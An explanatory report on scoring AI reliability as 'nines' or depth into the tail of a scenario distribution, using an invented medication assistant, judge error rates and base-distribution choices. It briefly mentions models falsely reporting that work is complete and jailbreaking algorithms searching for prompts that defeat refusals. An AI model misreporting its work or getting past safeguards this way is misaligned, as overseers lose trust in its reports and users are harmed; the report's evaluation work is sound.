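# Reporting AI reliability as depth into the tail of a scenario distribution

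## What a tail-depth score says

A tail-depth score measures an AI system's reliability by how rare a situation must be before the system stops performing acceptably. For example, a developer might report that an assistant is safe in all but one scenario in 100,000. On a logarithmic scale, that is a score of 5, since 100,000 is ten to the fifth power. The tail is the thin end of a probability distribution, where the unusual cases lie, and depth is how far into the tail failures begin.

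Tail-depth scores are appealing partly because ordinary test scores have bunched up near 100%. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a very large number of variants of the same school mathematics problems, taking a majority vote over repeated answers. On one problem, two of the models got more than 99.9% of the variants right, which would make them look equal on most leaderboards. Their failure rates were 0.0254% and 0.0614%, so one failed 2.4 times as often as the other, a difference that would be noticeable over millions of questions.

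An assessor can call a scenario rare only after defining what counts as a scenario and how often each one occurs. A scenario is one complete situation that the system faces, such as a user's prompt, an agent's task or a stretch of driving. The base distribution is the set of probabilities that the assessor assumes for these scenarios. Software engineers call it the operational profile, and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that two people running the same program can face different chances of failure because they use it differently. Zhao cites an old study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single fault that surfaces every five years would prevent 0.2.

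### Counting nines

The logarithmic scale comes from engineering, where people have long described a dependable service by the number of nines in its success percentage. Three nines means 99.9%, and five means 99.999%. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, calculates that a service with four nines, or 99.99%, can be down for 52.56 minutes a year. Google mostly counts requests instead of time, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always up. By that measure, a service with four nines that handles 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them. "Four nines" can therefore describe either minutes of downtime or failed requests.

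The mathematician Terence Tao proposed carrying the count over to risks in general, including accidents and illness, in *Nines of safety: a proposed unit of measurement of risk* (2021). Tao's definition is a formula:

nines = −log₁₀(probability of failure)

A failure probability of 1 in 1,000 gives 3, and the values in between come out as fractions. This is stricter than everyday usage. Google's *Service Level Objectives* describes 99.95% as "three and a half nines", while the formula gives 3.3. (A true 3.5 would be about 99.97%.)

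Tao argues for the unit because percentages mislead near the ends of the scale. Success rates of 98% and 99% look almost the same, but moving from one to the other halves the failure rate, a gain of 0.3 nines. Moving from 50% to 51% gains only 0.01. Nines can also be added when failure probabilities are multiplied. If a model fails once in 1,000 scenarios and a separate filter catches 99% of the failures, the combination has 3 + 2 = 5 nines, provided that the filter's misses are independent of what made the model fail. This is a strong assumption, because a question that causes a model to fail may well get past a filter built on a similar model.

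Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, said in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*) that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. He called this process a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines over about five years.

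This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and other people's experience differs. Google warns that one increment of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. A forum essay, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, goes further and argues that fixing problems one at a time may never make a system reliable enough. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a failure, there are about a trillion possible sources of failure, each too rare to matter alone. Commenters on the essay objected that real self-driving failures looked much simpler, such as software mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Which view is right presumably depends on whether a system's remaining failures have a few shared causes or thousands of separate ones, which a count of nines doesn't show.

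### From one failure rate to a distribution of risk

Nines summarize a system's reliability as a single failure probability. Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, recent work estimates a failure probability for each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. When the researchers took one response per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Most of the requests that had looked safe had a small probability of failure, which a single response was very unlikely to reveal.

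*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "elicitation probability" for the probability that one sampled response to a fixed prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. This is one kind of risk score, a number that measures how close the system comes to failure in a given scenario. A risk score need not be a probability. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) scores an agent in a simulated grid of traps by how far its average result falls short of the best possible.

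Once every scenario has a risk score, the base distribution over scenarios yields a distribution of scores, and its upper tail holds the scenarios where the system is at its worst. The survival function describes that tail. For any level t, it is the fraction of scenarios whose risk is above t:

S(t) = P(risk > t)

The depth of the level t is that fraction on a logarithmic scale:

depth(t) = −log₁₀ S(t)

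If one scenario in 10,000 has a risk above t, then S(t) = 0.0001 and t lies at depth 4. To score the whole system, the assessor sets a limit, the highest acceptable risk, and reports its depth. The tail quantile inverts this calculation, giving the risk score that only one scenario in n reaches. Jones and colleagues write it as Q(n), so Q(10,000) is the risk at depth 4.

The base of the logarithm needs checking in every source. Schwarzer and Niekum define depth with natural logarithms, so one task in eʸ reaches depth y. Depth 9 means about one task in 8,100 on their scale, but one in a billion in base 10. Dividing a natural-logarithm depth by 2.303 converts it to base 10, which this report uses from here on.

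Jones and colleagues wanted these quantities because the scenarios that matter most may be too rare for any test to include. They forecast Q(n) for large deployments by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a much smaller sample. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the work, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Schwarzer and Niekum imagine a chat model whose refusals tend to break down on only one prompt in 100 million. Testers who tried a million prompts would most likely never find one of these, but users who sent ten billion would send about a hundred.

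### One assistant, three depths

This report uses an invented example throughout to illustrate the definitions. A company runs an assistant that answers questions about medication. A scenario is one question from a user, and a failure is an answer that would lead the user to take a harmful dose or combination of drugs. Questions come in three kinds. Kind A covers everyday matters, such as whether to take ibuprofen with food. Kind B covers less common medicines and children's doses. Kind C covers rare combinations, such as a new antibiotic for someone who takes several drugs after a transplant. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every question of a given kind has the same probability of failure, which is its risk score. In reality, nobody would know these probabilities in advance.

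| Kind of question | Share of scenarios | Probability of failure | Contribution to the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 per million |
| B | 0.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 per million |
| C | 0.01% | 1 in 20 | 5.00 per million |
| All | 100% | | 6.98 per million |

One way to measure how deep into the tail this assistant stays safe is to start from its overall failure rate. This rate is the sum, over all kinds of scenario, of each kind's share multiplied by its probability of failure. It comes to about 7 in a million, and −log₁₀(0.00000698) is 5.2, so the assistant has 5.2 nines.

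Another assessor might judge scenarios one by one and pass each only if its risk is below 1 in 1,000. Kinds A and B pass, and kind C fails. Since kind C makes up one scenario in 10,000, the survival function at this limit is 0.0001 and the depth is 4. A stricter assessor might set the limit at 1 in 100,000. Kind B then fails as well, so 1% of scenarios lie above the limit and the depth is 2.

So the same assistant, with the same users, scores 5.2, 4 or 2, depending on the calculation. All three numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only "depth 4" or "five nines" can't tell which calculation was used. The first two scores differ because the overall rate includes the 19 in 20 kind C questions that the assistant happens to answer safely as successes, and the pass-or-fail count leaves them out. The difference between 4 and 2 comes entirely from the limit.

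The score also jumps as the limit changes. In this example, any limit from 1 in 10,000 up to just under 1 in 20 gives a depth of 4. At 1 in 20, no scenario exceeds the limit, so S falls to zero and the depth becomes infinite, although the assistant still gives dangerous advice to one kind C questioner in 20. Real risk scores spread out more smoothly, but a developer who picks the limit after seeing the results can still choose one that gives a flattering depth.

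Jones and colleagues give the underlying quantities separate names. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, which is how the 4 and the 2 were calculated. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour. For queries drawn at random, it follows from the overall rate. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. For the medication assistant, a batch of 1,000 questions will usually contain no kind C question, so its worst-query risk will usually be 1 in 10,000. A batch of 100,000 will contain about ten, so its worst-query risk is almost certainly 1 in 20.

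The overall rate is the natural choice for estimating how many people will be harmed, but it is a poor guide to who they are. Kind C makes up one in 10,000 scenarios and accounts for 72% of the failures, and the overall figure of 5.2 nines doesn't show that concentration. A pass-or-fail depth shows that a bad region exists and how rare it is, but not how far its scenarios exceed the limit. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average risk over a stated worst fraction of scenarios, is one way to include that severity.

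The example also shows that one step of Karpathy's march can take more than one fix. Fixing kind C completely would cut the failure rate to about 2 in a million, or 5.7 nines, a gain of only half a nine. A full extra nine means a rate of 0.7 in a million. Kinds A and B each contribute more than that, so the company would have to improve its answers to all three kinds.

### From a rate to a count of failures

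Suppose the assistant answers 10 million questions a day. At 6.98 failures per million, it would give about 70 harmful answers a day, or roughly 25,000 a year. About 50 of the daily 70 would go to the thousand people who ask kind C questions. A small clinic using the same assistant for 1,000 questions a day would see one harmful answer about every 143 days, yet both deployments could truthfully report 5.2 nines per question.

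Tao notes that nines depend on how many people face a risk and for how long. By his conversion rule, repeating an activity m times, independently, removes about log₁₀(m) nines. The clinic's 1,000 questions a day remove 3, leaving 2.2 nines against any failure on a given day. Its 365,000 questions a year remove 5.6, leaving −0.4. A negative number of nines has no literal meaning, but Tao takes it as a sign that failure is very likely. Here the exact chance of at least one failure in the year is 92%.

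The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of seeing any failure. Angell and colleagues remark in a footnote that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query will produce, on average, one harmful output a day if it receives a million queries a day. That average is correct, but they also equate it with the chance of at least one harmful output in a day, which is about 63% because some days bring two or three and others none. The two figures are close only when the expected number is well below one.

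*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) includes exposure in its definition of reliability, which is the probability of completing n future tasks without a failure. For a single task, this is one minus the ordinary failure probability. By this definition, the medication assistant's reliability is almost 100% for one question, about 50% for 100,000 questions and effectively zero for a day's 10 million.

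Duration matters in the same way when a scenario has no natural length, as with an agent's task that might take two minutes or two days. A car with five nines per minute of driving has only about 3.2 nines per hour, so a developer could improve the reported score just by cutting the driving into shorter scenarios. Zhao warns that failure probabilities per demand and failure rates per hour are not interchangeable, and converting one into the other requires knowing how many demands arrive in an hour.

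All these conversions except the expected count assume that failures are independent, and often they are not. Tao gives the example of a workforce in which most people always perform a task correctly and the untrained rest always fail. Asking a randomly chosen worker to do the task ten times is no riskier than asking once. Risk also varies among the medication assistant's users. Someone who asks ten kind A questions has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of receiving a harmful answer, while a transplant patient who asks ten kind C questions has a 40% chance, even if each answer is an independent draw. The company's expected number of failures is 70 a day whether they are spread across many users or repeatedly affect the same few patients.

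## Deciding which scenarios count and how often

Every score for the medication assistant depends on how often each kind of question comes up. In the example, these shares were given, including the 0.01% for kind C, the rare combinations of drugs. A real company would have to estimate them, and the smallest share is both the hardest to estimate and the most important.

Suppose the testers leave out kind C because nobody thought of transplant patients. The failure rate over the remaining questions is 1.98 in a million, so the score rises from 5.2 to 5.7 nines. If kind C is instead ten times as common as the company assumed, perhaps because a transplant clinic has started recommending the assistant, the rate is about 52 in a million and the score falls to 4.3, although the assistant is the same in both cases.

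Pass-or-fail depth can change more. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the depth equals the rarity of kind C, so it drops from 4 to 3 if kind C is ten times as common and becomes infinite if the testers leave it out. With the stricter limit of 1 in 100,000, the depth is 2.0 in all three cases, because kind B makes up nearly all of the failing share and is common enough to count accurately. Deeper scores depend more on the frequencies of scenarios that few people have counted.

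How often each type of question comes up affects ordinary accuracy too. Zhao gives the example of GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. It would get 87% right for someone whose questions were 90% the first type and 10% the second, and 59% for someone with the opposite mix.

### Where a base distribution can come from

An assessor can take the frequencies from records of real use, a trial with invited users, a model that writes scenarios, a template that fills each blank with every listed value equally often, or experts. Each source leaves something out and lets whoever controls it make the medication assistant look more reliable.

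| Source | Who controls it | What it tends to omit | A choice that would flatter the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged use | The developer | People who opted out, and anything too rare for the log | Use only the consumer app's log, without hospital accounts |
| Beta test | The developer, through its invitations | People who had no invitation or declined it | Invite mostly young, healthy people |
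| Generator model | Whoever writes its instructions | Questions that the generator rarely or never writes | Ask for "typical" questions about medicines |
| Uniform grid | Whoever writes the template | Real frequencies, and questions that don't fit the template | List twenty common drugs and no transplant drug |
| Expert-specified conditions | The experts and whoever appoints them | Conditions that nobody foresaw | Declare transplant patients outside the intended use |

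Logged use comes closest to what an assessor wants. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Conversations with an older model were a decent stand-in for those with its successor. They estimate that the change in conversations alone would have made their forecasts of misbehaviour rates wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most, or 0.4 nines.

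However, their sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. As the researchers disclose, it left out temporary chats, employees, Enterprise customers, the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from other companies' software. For a medication assistant, the missing conversations could easily be the ones that matter, because a hospital would probably build the assistant into its own software, and a patient with a frightening diagnosis might well prefer a temporary chat.

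Logs also run out in the tail. If one question in 10,000 is of kind C, a log of 10,000 questions has a 37% chance of containing none. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) deals with short logs by giving each group of similar questions a range of possible shares. The method starts from a prior, meaning a belief about the shares that counts as a certain number of imaginary observations, s. It fixes only s and allows every way of dividing those observations among the groups. If m of M logged questions belong to a group, the group's expected share lies between two values:

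m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

With no kind C questions in a log of 10,000, and s set to 2 (a common choice), the expected share of kind C is between zero and 0.02%, which puts the assistant's score between 4.9 and 5.7 nines. Reporting this wide range is more honest than reporting 5.7 just because the log happened to contain no transplant patients.

A beta test can supply scenarios before any log exists. Jones and colleagues note that it partly closes the gap between testing and deployment but can't capture changes over time. It also depends on who agrees to take part. WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, is a useful comparison because its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) sampled WildChat for *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* About 67%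 of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People presumably keep their more sensitive questions out of such a collection.

Generating the scenarios with a model avoids the privacy problem. To study requests for dangerous chemicals and biological agents, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that lacked the usual refusals. They instructed it to write queries and sampled 100,000 for each substance. The base distribution is then the distribution of queries that the model writes under those instructions. Anyone with the same model and instructions can reproduce it, which is an advantage over private logs. But its frequencies shift with small changes to the instructions, and nobody knows how they relate to the frequencies of real users' queries.

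A uniform grid at least makes the frequencies explicit. Kim and colleagues built about 100,000 variants of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers, and gave every variant equal weight. In a problem about a juggler's golf balls, about 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b came from variants in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Other single values accounted for 86% and 81% of failures in two other pairings of model and problem. Deleting 2/7 from the grid would raise gpt-oss-20b's score on the juggling problem by about 0.7 nines, and few readers would notice the deletion.

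A grid can also make a system look far worse than it is in use. If testers asked the medication assistant equal numbers of kind A, B and C questions, it would fail 1.7% of the time and score 1.8 nines. Kim and colleagues' selection also tends to make models look worse, because they left out pairings of model and problem with too few failures to measure. This distortion matters less to someone who only wants to compare two models on identical questions.

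Nuclear engineers have long relied on expert judgement to choose their input distributions. In *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (2002), Pál and Makai describe running a plant simulation many times with randomly varying inputs. Engineers decide which quantities vary and where to cut off any distribution that has no upper or lower limit. Cutting off the tail may be sensible for a reactor's water temperature, but it can remove the scenarios that a tail-depth score is meant to cover.

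Assessors can also combine sources, for instance by taking failure rates from a fixed test and frequencies from a log. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety tests and recommend this calculation:

estimated frequency of harm = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, using WildChat for the shares. The model refused 80.6% of test requests involving violence or extremism and 84.8% of those for sexual content, but sexual requests were over seven times as common in WildChat. By the formula, the model would comply with a sexual request in about 0.9% of all queries and with a violent one in 0.15%. (The published table gives 0.12% and 1.15%, which don't follow from its own inputs.) The calculation assumes that people word their requests much like those in the test.

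### A wording, a request or a kind of request

Phrasing matters a lot. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each. The rewrites kept the harmful meaning but used no tricks to get past a model's refusals. The researchers then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version using importance sampling, which draws likely failures more often than they occur and then corrects for the oversampling.

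Rewording alone often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance when asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". The published examples give only the worst of the 25 rewrites, so a typical change is smaller. But even if the other 24 rewrites never produced a harmful answer, this one would raise the average over all 26 versions to about 1%, more than 80,000 times the figure for the original wording.

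An assessor has to decide whether a scenario is one wording, one request in all its wordings, or a whole kind of request. The choice doesn't affect the overall failure rate as long as the frequencies are right, but it can greatly change a pass-or-fail depth. For example, the medication assistant might fail 1 in 20 kind C questions because one wording in 20 always leads to a harmful answer and the other 19 never do. If each wording is a scenario, only 5 in a million questions belong to scenarios with a failure rate above the limit of 1 in 1,000, and the depth is 5.3 instead of 4.

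Merging kinds of questions can hide the problem entirely. If the company combines kinds B and C into one category, "specialist questions", that category's average risk is about 6 in 10,000. This is below the limit, so every category passes and the depth is infinite.

Zhao suggests keeping two layers of frequencies, one for how often people make each request and another for how they word it. The overall failure rate is then:

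failure rate = Σ over requests [share of request × Σ over wordings (share of wording within request × risk of wording)]

For a pass-or-fail score, the request seems the best unit, with its risk averaged over the wordings people actually use, because patients can't be expected to know which phrasing of their question is safe. The frequencies of those wordings are hard to get. A paraphrasing model can supply 25 versions of a question, but it doesn't show which ones people type. Zhao also warns against counting the same variation twice. If the testers sampled real messages, the sample already includes the mix of wordings.

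### Turning operating conditions into a distribution

Vehicle engineers start from an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system should work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. The domain only specifies which conditions count, so engineers also need a probability for every combination of those conditions before they can call a scenario rare.

Those combinations have to be coarse. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that lighting, colours and textures can make a single junction look different in a practically infinite number of ways. Experts can specify "rain, urban, night", but they have to hope that recordings from varied real conditions cover the rest. The list will also miss things that didn't exist when the experts wrote it. Electric scooters, for example, are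 absent from many of the data sets used to train detection software, which would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) includes a condition that helps decide when it is fair to leave scenarios out. The surrounding system must ensure that the machine-learned part only receives inputs from inside its domain. By that standard, the medication company can't exclude kind C just by writing "not for transplant patients" in its terms of use. If patients ignore the terms and there is no check, the score stays at 5.2 nines. If the company adds a check that sends 90% of kind C questions to a pharmacist, the remaining 10% still count, and the score rises to 5.6.

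Engineers need to know whether a set of test scenarios resembles real driving conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this when nobody knows exactly how often each kind of scenario really occurs. Its worked example sorts scenarios into 32 categories using five factors with two values each: clear or bad weather, highway or urban road, day or night, light or heavy traffic, and a speed above or below 50 km/h.

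The assessor first guesses each category's share from expert opinion, traffic surveys or weather records. The guess has to account for conditions that tend to occur together. In the example, slow driving in heavy urban traffic on a night with bad weather makes up 1.7% of scenarios. Multiplying the overall frequencies of the five conditions, as if they were unrelated, would give only 0.7%.

The next step combines the guess with counts of what vehicles actually met. The guess gets a weight w, as if it were worth w observations:

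estimated share = (w × guessed share + observed count) / (w + number of observations)

Because the right weight is uncertain, the assessor does the calculation for a low value and a high one, here 5 and 20, which gives a range. The last step is to measure the total variation distance between the test suite and the estimate:

distance = ½ × Σ |share in test suite − estimated share|

A distance of 0 means the proportions are identical, and 1 means they have no overlap. At 0.05, the total probability of any group of categories differs by at most 5 percentage points.

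Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a distance of 0.0011 to 0.0045 for an invented suite of 1,600 scenarios and call the suite highly representative. This is surprising because they deliberately overweighted bad weather, urban roads, night, heavy traffic and low speeds. Their stated weightings put the suite about 0.11 from the guessed shares, over twenty times the highest published distance. The published distance also roughly doubles each time the weight on the guess doubles, so it would be zero if the guess had no weight. That happens only if the "observed" counts have the same proportions as the suite, so the example seems to compare the suite with itself. The method may still work with independent road data, but this example doesn't test that.

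A more basic problem is that a test suite can be very close to the true distribution and still give a misleading tail-depth score. Removing kind C from the medication assistant's tests changes the distribution by a distance of only 0.0001, yet it adds half a nine to the overall score and makes the pass-or-fail depth infinite. In general, a suite at distance d from the true distribution could miss a group of scenarios with total probability d, and the system might fail all of them. Even if the distance really is 0.0045, that alone can't support a claim of more than about 2.3 nines. Distance measures can catch a badly unbalanced test suite, but anyone claiming five nines needs separate evidence about the rare categories.

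### Attackers have no base rate

So far, this report has assumed that scenarios arise by chance. But an attacker looks for a question that makes the system fail, repeats it and perhaps publishes it, so the worst scenarios can become common because the system fails on them. If people copied a kind C question until it made up 1% of the medication assistant's traffic, the score would drop from 5.2 to 3.3 nines. Nobody could have predicted this from the previous month's logs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* separates security from reliability on the grounds that only security requires analysis of a malicious actor. Zhao also wants a separate argument for security.

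One sensible reply is to measure effort instead of frequency. The assessor gives the attacker a budget, such as 1,000 attempts, and asks how likely at least one is to succeed. The answer depends on how the attacker searches, so a budget means little unless the assessor also states what the attacker knows and does. An attacker who sends the medication assistant ordinary questions at random needs about 99,000 attempts for an even chance of a harmful answer, while one who already knows about kind C needs 14.

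Naming an attack generator supplies the missing distribution. The queries that Jones and colleagues' model wrote are one example, and Angell and colleagues suggest that the output of a jailbreaking algorithm, a program that searches for prompts to defeat a model's refusals, could be another. A developer can then state depth precisely, for example by reporting that fewer than one in 100,000 of the generator's prompts has more than a 1% chance of working. Two developers could compare their systems by using the same generator.

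But the result holds only for that generator. Jones and colleagues limit their forecasts to "non-adaptive adversaries", who don't adjust their approach when an attempt fails, but real attackers do adjust. Angell and colleagues note that existing jailbreaking algorithms often take one response per prompt and might need fewer prompts if they took more. Their own risk estimates could also guide an attacker's search. A developer could train its model to refuse this generator's prompts, which would improve the score but do little to protect against other attackers.

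Pál and Makai describe another option from nuclear safety, a "conservative" analysis in which engineers examine a deliberately unfavourable case and argue that any real situation must be safer. This needs no base rate, but someone has to know which case is the worst, and Pál and Makai warn that this is often impossible to foresee in a complicated system. The worst case seems at least as hard to foresee for language models, whose answers can change drastically when a prompt is paraphrased.

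The reply therefore works for comparing systems and for stating how much effort a known attack takes, but it doesn't give the rate at which attacks will succeed after release. Developers should report the two kinds of score separately, because merging them would require knowing what share of future traffic will be attacks.

### Who should choose the distribution

The developer has the best data and the strongest reason to choose data that favours its system. Williams and colleagues conclude that the strongest evidence comes from private conversations that only developers can access. An independent evaluator has less to gain from a high score, but usually sees only public data and the system's answers.

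Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, tested how much accuracy an outsider loses by using public data. They had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in private ChatGPT traffic. For 95% of the comparisons, the public-data rate was within a factor of about 11 of the real one, so an outsider's score could easily be off by a whole nine. Williams and colleagues put the typical error much lower, at 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data.

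The public data gave much worse estimates for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely reporting that work is complete, with errors about 37 times as large as for other kinds of misbehaviour. Outsiders also can't see the model's private reasoning, although hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. It took OpenAI's own logs to show that WildChat was a usable substitute, so an evaluator working alone wouldn't know which of its estimates to trust.

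A regulator typically has neither the system's logs nor day-to-day access to it, but it can set the same conditions for every company and collect reports of harm from all of them. A single official distribution would make scores comparable, but developers would tune their systems to it. It would also fit few actual users, because people at a transplant clinic, for example, have very different questions about medicines from people at a school.

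Existing standards leave much of this open. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 standard on AI in road vehicles, requires well-defined coverage of the operating domain but leaves the boundaries between categories to field-specific standards or, where none exist, to expert judgement. In practice, the developer may well hire those experts.

Dividing the work looks better than giving it all to one party. The developer would supply the logs and list every exclusion. An independent evaluator would define the categories and draw the sample before anyone saw results. The evaluator would work inside the developer's systems to keep conversations private. The regulator would name rare groups, such as transplant patients, that every test must include. The developer could then publish a score for each main group of users, for instance 5.2 nines for the general public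 and 4.3 for a group in which kind C questions are ten times as common.

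## Choosing the failure measure and the summary number

After choosing the scenarios, an assessor has to measure how the system performs in each one. The simplest measure is a yes/no label, such as whether the medication assistant's answer is harmful. Labels are easy to count and explain, but every safe answer gets the same label, whether the assistant was far from a mistake or only just avoided one. A test without failures therefore gives no hint of where failures will come from.

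A continuous risk score can separate those cases before anything goes wrong. For a language model, the natural score is the elicitation probability, which a tester can estimate by repeating the prompt. Asking a kind C question 100 times will produce about five harmful answers. Repetition works less well for kind B, where 100 answers have only a 1% chance of including a harmful one. Testers who can see the model's word-by-word probabilities can instead calculate how likely it is to write a particular harmful answer, as Jones and colleagues often do. This lets them score a prompt that has never produced a failure.

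For driving, even the yes/no label is hard to define. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming from behind. Whether that is "correct" depends on how much danger it creates for other people. They use time to collision instead, which is roughly the time left before the car would hit another vehicle if both kept moving as they are. They take the lowest value in each simulated drive and estimate the probability that it falls to a threshold γ or below:

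P(minimum time to collision ≤ γ)

A drive that comes within half a second of a crash and one that never comes within ten seconds both count as crash-free, but an engineer would want to investigate the first. The shortest time to collision during each drive distinguishes them, but a near miss is only a proxy for a crash. For example, a car that stops for no reason on an empty motorway gets a perfect score as long as no other vehicle approaches from behind.

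A common score for agents is regret, the amount by which a result falls short of the best possible one. Regret can show that an agent does badly at one kind of task even when it completes every task. Schwarzer and Niekum could calculate it because their simulated grid was small. In larger problems, nobody knows the best possible result. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, had language models write short programs that make decisions for computer systems, such as which requests a busy graphics processor should accept. Finding the ideal decisions can take hours even for small cases, so they compared each new program with an existing one on the same workload. Raw scores would have been misleading, because some workloads produce poor scores with any program.

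Some scores look like failure probabilities but measure something else. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) scores one response per prompt by a moderation model's confidence that the response is harmful. A score of 0.4 therefore means that the moderation model rated one response as somewhat likely to be harmful, whereas an elicitation probability of 0.4 means that four in ten responses to the prompt are harmful.

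### How judge errors limit the depth

Experts can't read millions of answers, so assessors usually have another language model label them. This judge makes two kinds of error. Its false alarm rate is the share of safe answers that it flags as harmful, and its catch rate is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the two to what the assessor sees:

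flagged rate = false alarm rate + (catch rate − false alarm rate) × true failure rate

Suppose the medication company's judge catches every harmful answer but also flags one safe answer in 10,000. It will flag about 107 answers in a million, although only 7 are harmful, and the score will fall from 5.2 nines to about 4.0. Even a perfect assistant would score only 4 nines. The false alarm rate therefore limits any score calculated directly from the judge's flags.

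The same thing happens whenever people search for something rare. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) cites an example of software searching for 10,000 documents in a rare language among 100 billion web pages. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, it would find 9,900 of the documents but also wrongly flag 10 million pages in other languages.

Many real judges err far more often than 1 time in 10,000. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, includes a human check of 500 responses. The judge had wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, or 14%, which would cap a score at 0.9 nines. The sample was stratified, so the rate in ordinary use may differ. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. The judge wrongly matched 3 of 94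 pairs, so the researchers treated any flagged rate below 3.2% as zero, which limits a score to 1.5 nines.

Missed failures, by contrast, make the system look more reliable than it is. If a judge raises no false alarms but misses a random half of all failures, the score rises by 0.3 nines at any depth, which is a fairly small error. But if the judge misses every kind C failure, the score rises to 5.7, as if the testers had left kind C out. This could happen in practice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better with explicit harms such as violence. Medication advice is presumably closer to finance. For attacks on a model's safeguards, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 6,442 samples and found the judges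 only slightly better than chance on average.

The judge may also record a failure that the score leaves out. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. Taken literally, that pass rate is an infinite number of nines. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge recorded suspected bugs in 125, but the pass-or-fail check ignored those notes and used only crashes, missing responses and a few fixed rules. Running some known failures through the whole labelling process would have exposed this.

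The easiest remedy for false alarms is for people to review what the judge flags. In a test of 10 million answers, the medication company's judge would flag about 1,070, of which 70 are harmful. A pharmacist could read them all, and the score would return to 5.2. But this review wouldn't find harmful answers that the judge missed. If the judge caught only half of the 70, the other 35 would be among nearly 10 million unflagged answers, and a pharmacist sampling those at random would have to read about 290,000 to find each one.

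Another remedy is to estimate the judge's error rates on a set of answers that people have also labelled, then solve the formula for the true rate:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models, together with a confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is close to zero. It cannot produce an estimate for the coffee agent, because the check flagged nothing and the formula therefore gives zero divided by zero.

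At five nines, even with a good judge, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's estimated false alarm rate. Suppose the company believes this rate is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1.1 in 10,000. The corrected score is then 4.8 nines instead of 5.2. If the real rate is 0.9 in 10,000, the corrected failure rate is negative.

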